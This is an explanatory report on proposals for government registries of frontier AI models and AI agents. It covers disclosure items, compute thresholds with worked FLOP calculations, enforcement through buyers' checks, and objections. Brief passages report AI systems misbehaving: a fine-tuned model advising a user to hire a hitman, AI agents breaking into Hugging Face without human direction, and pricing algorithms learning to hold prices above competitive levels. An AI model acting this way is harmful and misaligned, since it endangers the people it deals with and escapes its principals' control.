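# Government Registries for Advanced AI Models and Agents

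## What registration does in law and why it is proposed for AI

A government registry for AI is an official record in which a company or person must list an AI system, or certain facts about it, to offer or use it legally. Some proposals cover the large models behind today's AI products, and others cover AI agents, which are systems that act on somebody's behalf. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University, has argued for both kinds of registry, and most of the general argument for registration comes from her work.

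The models at issue are large neural networks, which perform a vast number of additions and multiplications to turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as a paragraph of text. The numbers that fix these operations are the model's parameters, or weights. A learning algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets them by trial and error over a huge body of data until the outputs come close to the desired ones. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability. Legislators usually set the threshold by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training.

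An AI agent is a system, usually built on such a model, that takes a general instruction, forms a plan and carries it out with tools. It can send an email, enter into a contract or run code. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, compares language models to copilots, which produce content on request, and agents to autopilots. His opening example is OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, which ordered groceries and booked flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser. The person or organisation for whom an agent acts is its principal. Many agents with different principals can run on one model, so a register of models would show who built the model but not which principal a particular agent acts for.

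Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, uses "registration" for a formal duty to make a person, business, piece of property or type of good known to a government agency as a condition of taking part legally in a jurisdiction. Licensing requires more than registration. A doctor must meet a standard of training before treating patients, whereas a company's founder files some basic details and no official judges the quality of the business. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, treat licensing agents as separate from registering them. They suggest that agents working in law, finance or critical infrastructure might one day need specialised training before admission, much as human practitioners do.

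Registration also does not have to make information public. Hadfield wants developers' disclosures about frontier models to stay confidential, as income reported to the tax office does. But her proposed register of agents would be public, because the people who deal with an agent are the ones who need it.

Registration and licensing overlap more than their definitions suggest. Lawyers and securities brokers must register to practise, and a regulator can punish misconduct by cancelling their registration. Hadfield wants governments to have a similar power over AI models and agents. Even when registration is easy to obtain, the power to cancel it gives the state much of the control that licensing would. Much of the disagreement over registration is about how far that power would go.

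### What older registries do

The idea behind Hadfield's argument comes from James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998), which describes how governments made their populations and territory "legible". Rulers needed an official map showing who was responsible for each plot before they could tax land, and they needed to know who people were before they could tax or conscript them. The Qin dynasty in China imposed legal surnames from the 4th century BCE, and European states did the same much later. In this report, legibility means the degree to which a government or court can identify something and know the facts needed to govern it.

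Hadfield draws more on Scott's description than on the warning in his subtitle, *How Certain Schemes to Improve the Human Condition Have Failed*. The official maps Scott describes replaced detailed local knowledge and left out overlapping uses of the same land. Any register of AI systems can have the same problem, because officials will see only what the registration form covers.

Company registration is the closest model for Hadfield's proposal to register AI agents. A business that wants to operate in a US state files a unique name, an address and the name of someone who will accept its legal papers. A customer with a claim can look up the entry and have the papers delivered to that person, without tracking down the shareholders. This delivery, called service of process, starts the lawsuit. Registration also lets the company sue in its own name, so both sides have some reason to trust a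 contract.

Vehicle registration uses unique vehicle identification numbers so that officials can tell apart otherwise identical cars of the same make. Telling copies apart is much harder with software, since anyone with access to a program can copy it at will. Hadfield (2024), in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*, concedes that lawmakers would have to decide what counts as a distinct "instance" of an agent. She thinks they can, because law routinely draws such artificial boundaries, for example when it requires a partnership to dissolve formally before it ceases to exist.

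The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires entries for both the establishments that make, distribute or import medical devices and the devices they market. A regulator of AI could similarly require entries for developers, models or both. Under securities law, companies register individual offerings, so registering one sale of shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does not cover the next. Securities registration is the better comparison for a developer that releases several models a year.

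These registers serve two purposes that people debating AI often conflate. The FDA's lists and the SEC's filings help a regulator see what is on the market and oversee it. The company register helps a private person bring a defendant to court. Hadfield assigns the regulatory purpose, legibility, to model registration and the judicial purpose, accountability, to agent registration. The arguments for the two purposes rest on different facts, and a reader could accept one and reject the other.

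### Why existing rules may miss general-purpose models

According to Hadfield, until late 2022 governments could keep track of AI well enough without a register. Developers built most systems for one task, such as telling a malignant tumour from a benign one or predicting whether an applicant would repay a loan. Each system was part of a product or business process, and a hospital, bank or employer that regulators already knew was responsible for it. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act followed this pattern, borrowing from product-safety law and sorting AI by use.

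General-purpose models do not fit the pattern, because nobody can list their uses in advance. The same model may draft a contract in one firm and answer a teenager's messages in another. Hadfield compares these models with electricity, which governments regulate at the source as well as in the appliances that run on it. The comparison shows that it can make sense to regulate a general-purpose technology itself, but not what the rules for AI should be, since engineers understand how a power grid behaves far better than anyone understands a frontier model.

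Hadfield makes that ignorance part of her argument. When ordinary software fails, an engineer can trace the fault to code that a person wrote. Nobody can yet do this reliably with a large neural network. She cites an experiment in which Betley and colleagues gave a trained model further training on examples of insecure code. The model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also advised a user unhappy with a spouse to hire a hitman. An inspector who checked only the model's coding would have missed this.

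Outsiders struggle to get evidence about frontier models because developers protect their data and training methods with trade-secret law and confidentiality agreements, and university laboratories cannot afford to reproduce the largest models. By contrast, a regulator can buy a car and crash it, and patents disclose how many important inventions work. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, provide only some of the missing evidence, because their developers often withhold the training data and methods. According to Hadfield and Koh, smaller open models also do not show all the behaviour of larger ones.

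Governments obtain commercial secrets in other fields. Tax authorities read company accounts, and drug inspectors enter factories. Hadfield and Koh point out that those powers rest on an earlier decision about what firms must do, which determines what officials may ask to see. With frontier AI, officials need information before they can decide whether to regulate the models at all, and that information is inside the firms. Registration is meant to solve this problem by requiring disclosure before anyone has agreed on a safety standard. Hadfield and two co-authors proposed such a registry for large models in 2023.

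If developers do not understand why their models behave as they do, as the argument for disclosure assumes, they cannot explain that behavior to a registry. The registry would collect only what firms know, such as a model's size and test results. Firms may also slant what they report. Hadfield and Koh note that banks tend to game regulators' stress tests, and they expect AI companies to have considerable room to do the same. The case for disclosure survives these problems because even partial information would give the government more than voluntary publication does. But a registry needs staff who can question an entry.

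### An agent with $100,000

The argument about agents begins with a test that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now heads Microsoft AI, proposed in 2023 to replace Alan Turing's test of conversation. In the test, an AI system receives $100,000 and has to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Suleyman was interested in the system's capability, but Hadfield uses the test as a thought experiment to show how many legal relations such a system would enter.

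Suppose the agent decides to sell desk lamps. It pays a survey firm to find out what buyers want, which is a contract for services. It orders stock from a factory, books a warehouse and a carrier, and agrees on who bears the loss if a shipment burns. If it hires someone to photograph the lamps, employment law applies. The lamps have to meet safety rules, their design may infringe another firm's rights, and the agent's pricing may break competition law. Every sale is a contract with a consumer. The business can also be the injured party. If the factory lies about the wiring, somebody must be entitled to sue for fraud.

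There is also an internal relation between the agent and the user who instructs it. Kolt asks whether the agent may use any profitable platform, when it must report back or seek consent, and whether it may pass work to other agents. The common law of agency has long dealt with such questions where one person acts for another. Kolt finds it useful for describing the problems but doubts that its usual remedies, such as monitoring and enforcement, will work on systems that act very fast and make decisions people cannot interpret.

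If a factory deals with an AI agent and goes unpaid, it would naturally sue the agent's user. Hadfield argued in 2024 that the factory's owner may struggle to find that user, who may have given the instruction months earlier, and no specific rule required the user to disclose a name. Tracing the user costs money, and people enforce their rights less often when doing so is expensive. A company in the same position would have an address on file. Hadfield therefore proposed that every agent trading on its own should have a registered identity, so that anyone who deals with it can find a person or business accountable for it.

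A register can give the factory's owner a user to sue, but the owner may still lose the case. Courts mostly hold people responsible for what they could have foreseen or prevented, and a principal is ordinarily liable only for acts within the agent's actual or apparent authority. When the instruction is as broad as "make $1 million", it is hard to tell what the user could have foreseen or prevented, or what the agent had authority to do. Hadfield and Koh therefore think that new liability rules may be necessary, and a register cannot supply them.

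The evidence for this part of the argument is still thin. Hadfield cites no lawsuit that failed because the claimant could not identify the person behind an agent. The most prominent recent incident supports the argument only in part. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a human directing the attack. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), writing in the magazine *AI Frontiers*, acknowledge that investigators eventually traced the agents to OpenAI, which the investigators did without a public register of agents. The article is concerned with the next case, in which a malicious user hides the evidence or an agent runs on poorly monitored computers with no human principal.

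### What it means to call an AI system an actor

Hadfield describes agents as new actors in the economy because of what they do. A system that places orders, sets prices and hires people affects everyone it deals with, whether or not it is conscious. Pricing software already affects customers in this way. Hadfield and Koh report laboratory studies in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and a study of German petrol stations that found evidence of the same thing in a real market.

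The word "social" extends the point beyond trade, because people also rely on one another to keep to norms and promises. Hadfield said in 2024 that she feared one effect of large numbers of agents would be to disrupt this cooperation, partly because agents would deal with each other in ways that nobody can predict from testing one system alone.

Registration implies nothing about moral status. Cars are registered but have no rights. Legislators gave companies, which have no feelings, many legal rights because it was useful to let them own property and be sued in their own names. Lawmakers could one day treat agents similarly, and Hadfield takes that possibility seriously, but a register that links each agent to a human or corporate principal does not require it. Hadfield and colleagues set aside the question of agents' own wellbeing as separate.

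It is hard to say how far agents have entered economic life. Hadfield and colleagues cite a July 2026 report in which Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, said that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human and that requests from AI agents have risen by over 1,700%. These figures measure web activity, not how many organisations let agents sign contracts or spend money. The non-human share also includes simple automated programs, and the rise in agent requests may be from a small base, since no starting level is given. Information about the agents themselves is also scarce. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues published in 2026, covered 30 leading agents in use and found that most came from developers who shared little about safety, evaluations or effects on society, according to a summary in *Governance & Regulation*, an online survey of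 research on agents.

### The objection that AI is a normal technology

The best-known opposing view comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, a paper by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies and that its risks call more for resilience (the capacity of institutions to withstand and recover from harm) than for drastic controls on the technology. They expect AI's economic effects to come slowly, because firms must build products and reorganise work before a new capability changes much.

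On this view, existing law already covers most of what matters. A bank that refuses loans unlawfully is answerable whether a clerk or a model made the decision. The manufacturer of a faulty product faces liability, and a person who uses software to commit fraud is still guilty of it. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) records that US regulators were applying their sector rules to predictive systems in employment, credit, housing and public benefits for years before ChatGPT. The Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025) concludes that lawmakers should regulate specific applications and that targeting advanced models is a mistake.

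Narayanan and Kapoor refined the position in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026). They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts activity because of anticipated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. Their main example is a policy to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. They argue that because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, a government could enforce such a policy only by licensing releases and restricting open models, and the measures would have to become stricter as the technology advanced. They would rather strengthen defences for hospitals and power grids, or screen orders for synthetic DNA.

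Hadfield does not believe that AI is a normal technology that ordinary legal methods can govern, because it disrupts those methods. Regulators can see less of the industry, and courts have less power over the parties. Her better argument, which does not depend on that belief, is that leading scientists disagree about how dangerous the models are, officials have no independent means of judging between them, and a disclosure duty would produce evidence for either side. *Radical Optionality* adds that governments need years to build the staff and institutions to oversee a powerful technology, so they cannot wait for proof that they need them.

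The two camps disagree less about disclosure than their slogans suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay treats reducing uncertainty as a top policy goal, and their 2026 essay lists transparency and auditing among the measures both sides support. A registry that was created by ordinary statute and collected only facts would score low on their scale of extraordinary measures. But their objections to licensing would apply if a government suspended a model's registration to keep it off the market because of harm it might cause.

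For agents, the dispute is narrower still. Hadfield and colleagues grant that tort, property and company law may be enough to hold someone accountable for what agents do, without giving the agents themselves any rights. But a lawsuit under any of these laws needs a defendant who can be named and located. The state may have to keep a register for that purpose, or banks, platforms and private identity services may supply the names anyway. The answer depends on how often agents trade without an identifiable principal, and nobody has yet published a reliable count.

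## Registering frontier models: which models and what is disclosed

The proposal for a model registry dates from July 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the largest model on offer. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) called on governments to set up national registers of large generative models. They suggested that a secure office in the US Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the American register, perhaps starting under existing export-control law. A year later, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), including Hadfield, worked out the idea in detail in *AI Model Registries*.

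In both proposals, the developer registers the model. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly set no deadline, but they would make it unlawful to deploy or use an unregistered model, so in practice a developer would have to register before release. McKernon and colleagues explicitly require registration before any member of the public can download the model or use it over the internet.

McKernon and colleagues also considered requiring registration earlier. The FDA requires drug companies to register a new drug before clinical trials begin, and nuclear facilities go through review from the design phase. Early filing would warn officials sooner, but a developer halfway through training cannot yet report the final compute or what the finished model can do, and many experimental models never reach the public. With later registration, a model that a company uses only internally never enters the register.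 McKernon and colleagues accept that such a model can do harm, for instance if someone steals its weights, and would like governments to review models earlier once they have the staff.

After release, the developer would confirm or correct the entry twice a year. Related versions could share one entry as a "family", much as the FDA lets a company register several strengths of one drug together. A new version would need a full filing only if it exceeded the family's previous maximum by some margin, such as 20%, in size, training compute, data or a specific dangerous capability. If the largest member of a family used 10^26 FLOP, a version trained with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP would normally need only its name added. The strictest duty that applies to any version would apply to the whole family, to discourage developers from putting all their models into one.

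### What the developer would disclose

A token is a small piece of data, such as a word or part of a word, and developers measure training data in tokens. A model's active parameters are the parameters it uses to process a given token, which in some designs are a small fraction of the total.

| Item | 2023 proposal | 2024 report | What an official could infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Who is training the model | Legal name, registration number, address, emergency contact | Whom to call, or to penalise, after an incident |
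| Training compute | A possible measure of size | Total including later training, accurate to 10% | How close the model is to the frontier |
| Parameters | A possible measure of size | Total (accurate to 10%) and active | Roughly what the model costs to run |
| Training data | A description | Number of tokens (accurate to 5%) and broad types | Whether the model learned from, say, genetic data |
| Methods and design | Training methods | General architecture, number and types of layers, any external memory | Whether a new technique or sheer scale explains a jump in ability |
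| Tests | No separate item | Methods and results of tests already run | What the developer looked for and what it never checked |
| Capabilities and risks | Known capabilities | Main uses, other uses found in development, risks found in tests | Which models need a closer look |
| Openness | No separate item | Licence, and public access to weights, data and code | Whether the developer could withdraw a faulty model |
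| Hardware | No separate item | Total computing capacity and any cloud provider | Whether the reported training run was physically possible |
| Security | No separate item | Protection of weights, data and code | How easily a thief could obtain the model |

Several of these items are more useful together. Suppose a developer reports a run of 10^26 FLOP on a cluster with a capacity of 2 × 10^19 operations a second. Even at full capacity the run would take about 58 days, so an official could question a claim that it finished in three weeks. McKernon and colleagues leave out data centre locations, because a leak would help saboteurs and spies.

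The two texts differ most on training data. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly want developers to describe it. The 2024 report lists "provenance" in its summary, but its detailed recommendations leave out the source and copyright status of the data. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to resist a disclosure that could expose them to lawsuits and give away a commercial advantage, and they fear that this resistance would delay the whole registry. In her 2026 article, Hadfield again asks for the nature and sources of the data, and also for the developer's tests and what it knows about the model's risks. Without the sources, officials could learn that a model was trained on recordings of human voices but not whether the speakers had agreed to it.

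Neither text requires developers to run any tests, because there is no agreement yet on which tests are good, and neither requires them to submit the weights. This makes filing easier, but a developer who tests less has less to report, so an official would have to treat a short list of tests as a finding in itself. Both texts would keep most of the filing confidential and penalise false entries. The 2023 proposal sets loss of registration as the minimum penalty, and McKernon and colleagues add fines proportional to turnover.

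### A threshold set by what governments do not know

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly wanted the threshold slightly above GPT-4. Hadfield later explained that they chose this point because the government knew nothing about models beyond it, not because they thought danger began there. By July 2023 anyone could use GPT-4 and study its answers, but only the companies building its successors knew anything about them.

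The choice follows from the purpose of the register, since legislators want the filings partly to find out which models are dangerous. Being on the register would therefore not imply that a model is dangerous. The threshold should also change over time, as Hadfield expected it to. As officials come to understand one generation of models, they can raise it to the next.

McKernon and colleagues are less consistent about this. They say that the register should hold the models that might cause significant harm or disruption, and they treat size as a stand-in for capability. Yet they picked their numbers so as to leave out every model released before January 2024 and catch the next generation, which is close to the 2023 reasoning. A developer would have to register a model that met any one of these conditions:

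- training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP;
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data;
- at least 10^12 active parameters;
- training compute of at least 10^23 FLOP, if the model trained mainly on data about certain high-risk fields or has demonstrably made dangerous work in them easier.

The high-risk fields are nuclear technology, chemical weapons and toxicity, biology, cyber attack, and AI that can copy or improve itself. The condition covering these fields is one that does depend on danger. It would cover a biology model that is nowhere near the frontier and has a thousandth of the general threshold's compute.

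### How to count to 10^26

A common rule of thumb for the compute needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. To process one token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, so the total is six. For a model that uses only some of its parameters at a time, N is the number of active parameters.

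Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP

On this figure alone, the developer would not have to register under the general compute condition. Suppose the developer then uses another 3 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training process rewards good answers. The total is now 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP, so the developer must register unless the law counts only the initial training.

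McKernon and colleagues would count the later training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, use "training compute" for the initial phase only, so the two definitions would lead to different results for this model. The difference mattered little when initial training took about 99% of the compute. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put the share of later training at 10 to 20%, and many expected it to grow. The share in this example is 29%. If it were 20%, the total would be 9 × 10^25, and the model would avoid registration under either definition.

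The permitted error also matters this close to the threshold. A developer whose true total was 1.02 × 10^26 could report 9.2 × 10^25 and still be within the 10% that McKernon and colleagues allow. A legislator who adopted their figures would need to specify whether the true or the reported total determines if a developer must file.

The formula also shows what the other conditions add. A model with 20 billion parameters and 10^14 training tokens uses only 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but its developer would have to register it because of the amount of training data. A model with 10^12 active parameters and 5 trillion tokens uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP and would have to be registered because of its size alone. Meta's Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters and, by the estimate that McKernon and colleagues cite, about 16 trillion training tokens. That gives 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model falls well short of every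 general condition.

Ball and Ramakrishnan list further questions that a statute would have to settle. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved point, so a statute must specify whether the repeated work counts twice. Many developers train on text written by another model, and the compute used to produce that text might also count. If a model keeps learning after release, all the compute used to run it might count as training. These questions can be answered, but different states could answer them differently, and a developer near the threshold would have a reason to choose the most favourable reading.

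*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes one such rule, under which fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) would count once it uses more than 15% of the compute of the initial training. In the example above, the later training uses 42% as much compute as the initial run, so such a rule would cover the model if it applied to reinforcement learning.

### Efficiency, distillation and inference

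Even a perfect count of training compute may not show how capable a model is, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed halves every eight or nine months. If that rate held for two years, a developer could then match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP using about 1.3 to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this trend the most widely discussed structural threat to governance by compute. It also cites the researcher Sara Hooker, who considers fixed thresholds shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk keeps changing.

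How much this matters depends on the purpose of the threshold. If the register is meant to list dangerous models, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve, because a cheap model in 2026 can do what only an expensive one could do in 2024. If it is meant to list models that governments do not yet understand, the cheap model is less of a concern, because officials have already had two years to study its equal, and the threshold should rise with the frontier. A single threshold cannot serve both purposes, and a legislature that does not choose between them will not know whether to raise or lower it.

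A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models. Developers keep spending more and compute keeps getting cheaper, so training runs that were once exceptional become ordinary. The research group Epoch AI had counted 30 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP by April 2025, as cited in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025).

Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. As *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains, the small model inherits performance that came from the larger model's compute, so its own training compute is a poor guide to its ability. A student model with 20 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would take 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about a hundredth of the general threshold, however large its teacher was. The 2023 proposal includes training methods among its disclosures, which would probably reveal that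 a model was distilled. The itemised list of 2024 has no entry for a teacher model, and adding one would be an easy improvement.

Inference, or running a model after training, poses a harder problem. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which works through a question at length before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP. The same model also does better on many tasks when given more time to work on them. Other leading developers soon adopted the method.

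*Beyond Training* (2026) claims that an ability which would otherwise require 10^26 FLOP of training may need only 10^24 if the model uses enough compute at inference. This hundredfold saving is unlikely to hold for every task, since extra thinking helps more with a proof than with a fact the model never learned. Still, there is a legal gap, because none of the threshold regimes that the paper compares attaches any duty to inference.

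Unlike the efficiency argument, this one also weakens the case for a compute threshold meant to catch models the government does not understand. In September 2024, o1-mini was such a model, and a compute threshold would probably have missed it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends including inference in any measure of a model's performance. That would be hard to do with a single number, because customers decide after release how much inference the model uses. A registry could instead ask developers to state how much inference each reported test result used.

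Another option is to define the frontier by performance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) covers general-purpose models and systems that are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. This definition adjusts as models improve and fits Hadfield's reasoning better than a compute threshold does. It is less practical as a legal trigger, because a developer would have to know its rivals' results to tell whether it must file, and could avoid filing by testing less. A developer can estimate compute before training starts.

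So compute still works as a first filter for the largest models, provided that the law counts later training and someone updates the threshold. It works badly as the only filter, and McKernon and colleagues intended capability tests to replace their proxies once the tests are good enough.

### Registering developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these counting problems by regulating companies. Their paper, which the Carnegie Endowment published in July 2025, proposes duties for any developer that spends a very large sum on advanced AI. Their sample wording covers a person or company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They leave open what the duties would be, which could range from simple disclosure to supervision as strict as that of nuclear plants.

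Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier AI developer is more like a bank than a drug maker, since it keeps modifying its models and combining them with other software. US law regulates many banks according to the institution's size, because a bank's products change quickly and a failure anywhere in the bank can make a safe product dangerous. Drug law instead regulates each drug, which does not change once it has left the factory.

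If developers reported at regular intervals, nobody running a registry would have to decide what counts as a new model. Each developer would report any major new capability or dangerous tendency in the systems it is training, storing or using, and would report big decisions between the regular reports. This would cover models that are never released, which the 2024 design does not. It would also cover groups of small models that work together, even if each is below any compute threshold. Officials could also ask about risks that are not properties of a model, such as a disloyal employee or a stolen algorithm.

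A spending threshold also has drawbacks. A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under it. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier, an attempt would be obvious. They are more worried about dangerous models from smaller developers. If models well behind the frontier could help somebody make a biological weapon, a $1 billion threshold would not cover the companies that sell them, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this.

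The sample wording also shifts some of the problem of definition to the company's accounts. It covers work whose "express or foreseeable aim" is a model with broad abilities comparable to human ones, so a company would have to decide which salaries, chips and failed experiments served that aim. Auditors are at least used to checking spending. A list of approved companies also would not tell buyers whether a particular model is registered, and the registry proposals depend on buyers to check.

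A government can register both developers and models. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a mixed design, in which training at least one model above 10^26 FLOP brings a developer under the law, and its duties then cover all its activities. According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York's RAISE Act has two tiers, with the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers". A registry could keep one entry for each large developer, list its models underneath, and add separate entries for high-risk models from smaller firms. The FDA's paired lists of establishments and devices already work in roughly this way.

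### What filing would cost, and for whom

Large companies can spread the cost of paperwork over more revenue than small ones can, so opponents of registration argue that it would protect the firms it is meant to oversee. Hadfield thinks the disclosures should not be a major burden on any developer, because a well-run company needs to know these things about its own models anyway.

The best available evidence on how much work registration would take comes from a similar proposed requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a rule the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024, would require developers of very large models and owners of large computing clusters to report every quarter. According to SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies,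 the department estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for up to 15 companies. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or 83 hours per report.

SIIA's members said the real figure would be considerably higher. CCIA (2024), an association of computer and communications firms, asked for reports once or twice a year. Both groups represent companies that would have to file, so they have reason to stress the burden, but the department's figure was also only a forecast. McKernon and colleagues also rejected quarterly reports as too frequent, so their design has two updates a year.

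The department's estimate of 333 hours would add little to a frontier developer's costs, even if it were far too low. *Defending Compute Thresholds* puts the cost of training a model with 10^26 FLOP at around $100 million. If staff time costs $200 an hour, an assumption made here for illustration, 333 hours would cost about $67,000, or less than 0.1% of the training cost. If the true number of hours were ten times higher, the share would still be under 1%.

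*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a much larger figure, a 2021 estimate that compliance with the EU AI Act could make up as much as 17% of the total cost of an AI system. That estimate does not measure the cost of registration, because it covers the whole Act, whose requirements for high-risk systems go far beyond filling in a form. It is still a fair warning about what might follow if a government turned registration into licensing.

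The objection is stronger against the lower threshold for high-risk fields. At the same price per operation, a model trained with 10^23 FLOP would cost about $100,000, so a filing burden of $67,000 a year would equal two-thirds of the training cost. A university laboratory with a biology model might well decide not to release it. McKernon and colleagues warn against overloading small organisations, but their proposal has no shorter form for them. A shorter form would be easy to write, since an official worried about a small biology model mainly needs to know who made it, what data went into it and who can download it.

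In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected that compute thresholds could burden open-source projects while missing some high-performing models. The 2024 design also requires every registrant to be a legally recognised entity, so a loose group of volunteers would have to incorporate or find a sponsor before publishing a qualifying model.

Thresholds exist partly to spare small firms, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out. A high threshold answers most of the entrenchment objection while it stays high, but a fixed number of operations gets cheaper to reach every year. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, addressed this by adding a second threshold, a training compute cost of more than $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger would exempt small companies entirely, including any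 whose models warranted scrutiny.

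## Making buyers check registration, and switching a model off

The 2024 design includes fines but relies mainly on customers to make developers register their models. In 2023, Hadfield and colleagues proposed banning companies, individuals and public bodies from using unregistered models. Hadfield's 2026 article limits the penalties to commercial buyers who fail to check that a model is registered. She compares these buyers to employers, who must check that a new worker may legally work in the country, and to banks, which must check a company's registration before opening an account for it. McKernon and colleagues give the example of US pharmacists, who face penalties if they dispense a controlled drug without checking that a licensed practitioner wrote the prescription.

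Hadfield would put a similar duty on anyone who deals with an agent. An agent struck off the register for breaking the law would then lose most of its economic value. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, suggest making businesses that skip the check jointly liable. They do not expect the market alone to produce enough checking. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it, and a dishonest agent may present false credentials. Some buyers want anonymity, and others would rather not know, because checking costs money and drives away business. A lighter version of their rule would cover only high-risk fields such as finance, health care and driving.

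### From registration to refusal

A developer files its disclosures and receives a unique identifier and a digital certificate, much like the one behind the padlock symbol in a web browser. McKernon and colleagues propose publishing a searchable list of registered models, so that a buyer can confirm a model's entry before signing a contract, without seeing the confidential filing. If officials later suspend the entry, the buyer sees the suspension at the next check and has to stop using the model, and the developer loses the revenue.

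How soon a buyer stops using a suspended model depends on how often it checks the registry. A buyer who checks only at the time of purchase might not learn of a suspension until the contract comes up for renewal. Hadfield suggests that software could check at each call to the model's API (application programming interface), through which a customer's program sends requests and receives answers. Arbel and colleagues expect a check of an agent's credentials to take 100 to 300 milliseconds. A business that made 50,000 calls a day and waited 0.2 seconds for each check would wait nearly three hours a day in total, though no single request would be much slower. If its software checked once an hour instead, it would make 24 checks a day and still stop within an hour of a suspension.

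If buyers must check the registry before every call to a model, a fault in the registry's computers could stop every registered model in the country. The law could let buyers rely on their last check for some hours, but a suspension might then take just as long to reach them.

Fines alone are hard to enforce. McKernon and colleagues propose basing them on turnover, because a fixed fine is hard to set when some developers are small academic teams and others are immensely rich companies. But officials still have to find the violation, and a shortage of auditors can seriously weaken enforcement, as it has at tax authorities. A government may also be unable to collect from a foreign developer with no assets in the country. It can, however, regulate the developer's local customers. If local hospitals and software firms cannot lawfully buy an unregistered model, a foreign developer has to register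 in order to sell to them.

### A hospital, a reseller and a home user

Suppose a developer runs one model on its own servers for three customers. A hospital uses it through the API to summarise patients' notes. A software reseller has built it into a booking program that 400 small clinics use. A home user chats with it through an app. The registry suspends the model at 9 a.m., and commercial buyers' software checks the register every hour.

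| Customer | If the developer obeys | If the developer ignores the order | What breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Loses the model at once | Must stop by 10 a.m. | Doctors go back to reading full notes |
| Reseller | Loses the model at once | Must stop by 10 a.m. | Booking fails at 400 clinics, which may want refunds |
| Home user | Loses the model at once | Can probably carry on | Unfinished work in the app |

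Buyers' checks matter only when the developer disobeys an order to switch a model off. If the developer obeys, it stops serving the model and everyone loses access at once, including the home user, whom McKernon and colleagues think it would be a waste of public money to prosecute.

Switching the model off quickly could do the most harm at the hospital. Doctors can read the notes themselves, but if the hospital used the model to decide which scans a radiologist sees first, an urgent case might wait. A replacement model may answer the same request differently, so the hospital would want to test it before relying on it. A statute could give hospitals a few days to change over while public access stops at once. The reseller's losses are mainly financial. McKernon and colleagues expect large customers to demand a contractual guarantee that a model is registered, which could let the reseller recover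 some of its losses from the developer.

### Copies, internal use and people who never register

A hospital that has downloaded an open-weight model can run it on its own machines, so the developer can't cut off its access. Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check the register before using such a copy internally. She treats the question as less pressing for now, on the grounds that open-weight models are considerably smaller than GPT-4 and so not at the frontier. But size is a poor guide to ability. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that the best open models are only months behind the best closed ones, and GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so open models at least as capable as GPT-4 have been available for some time.

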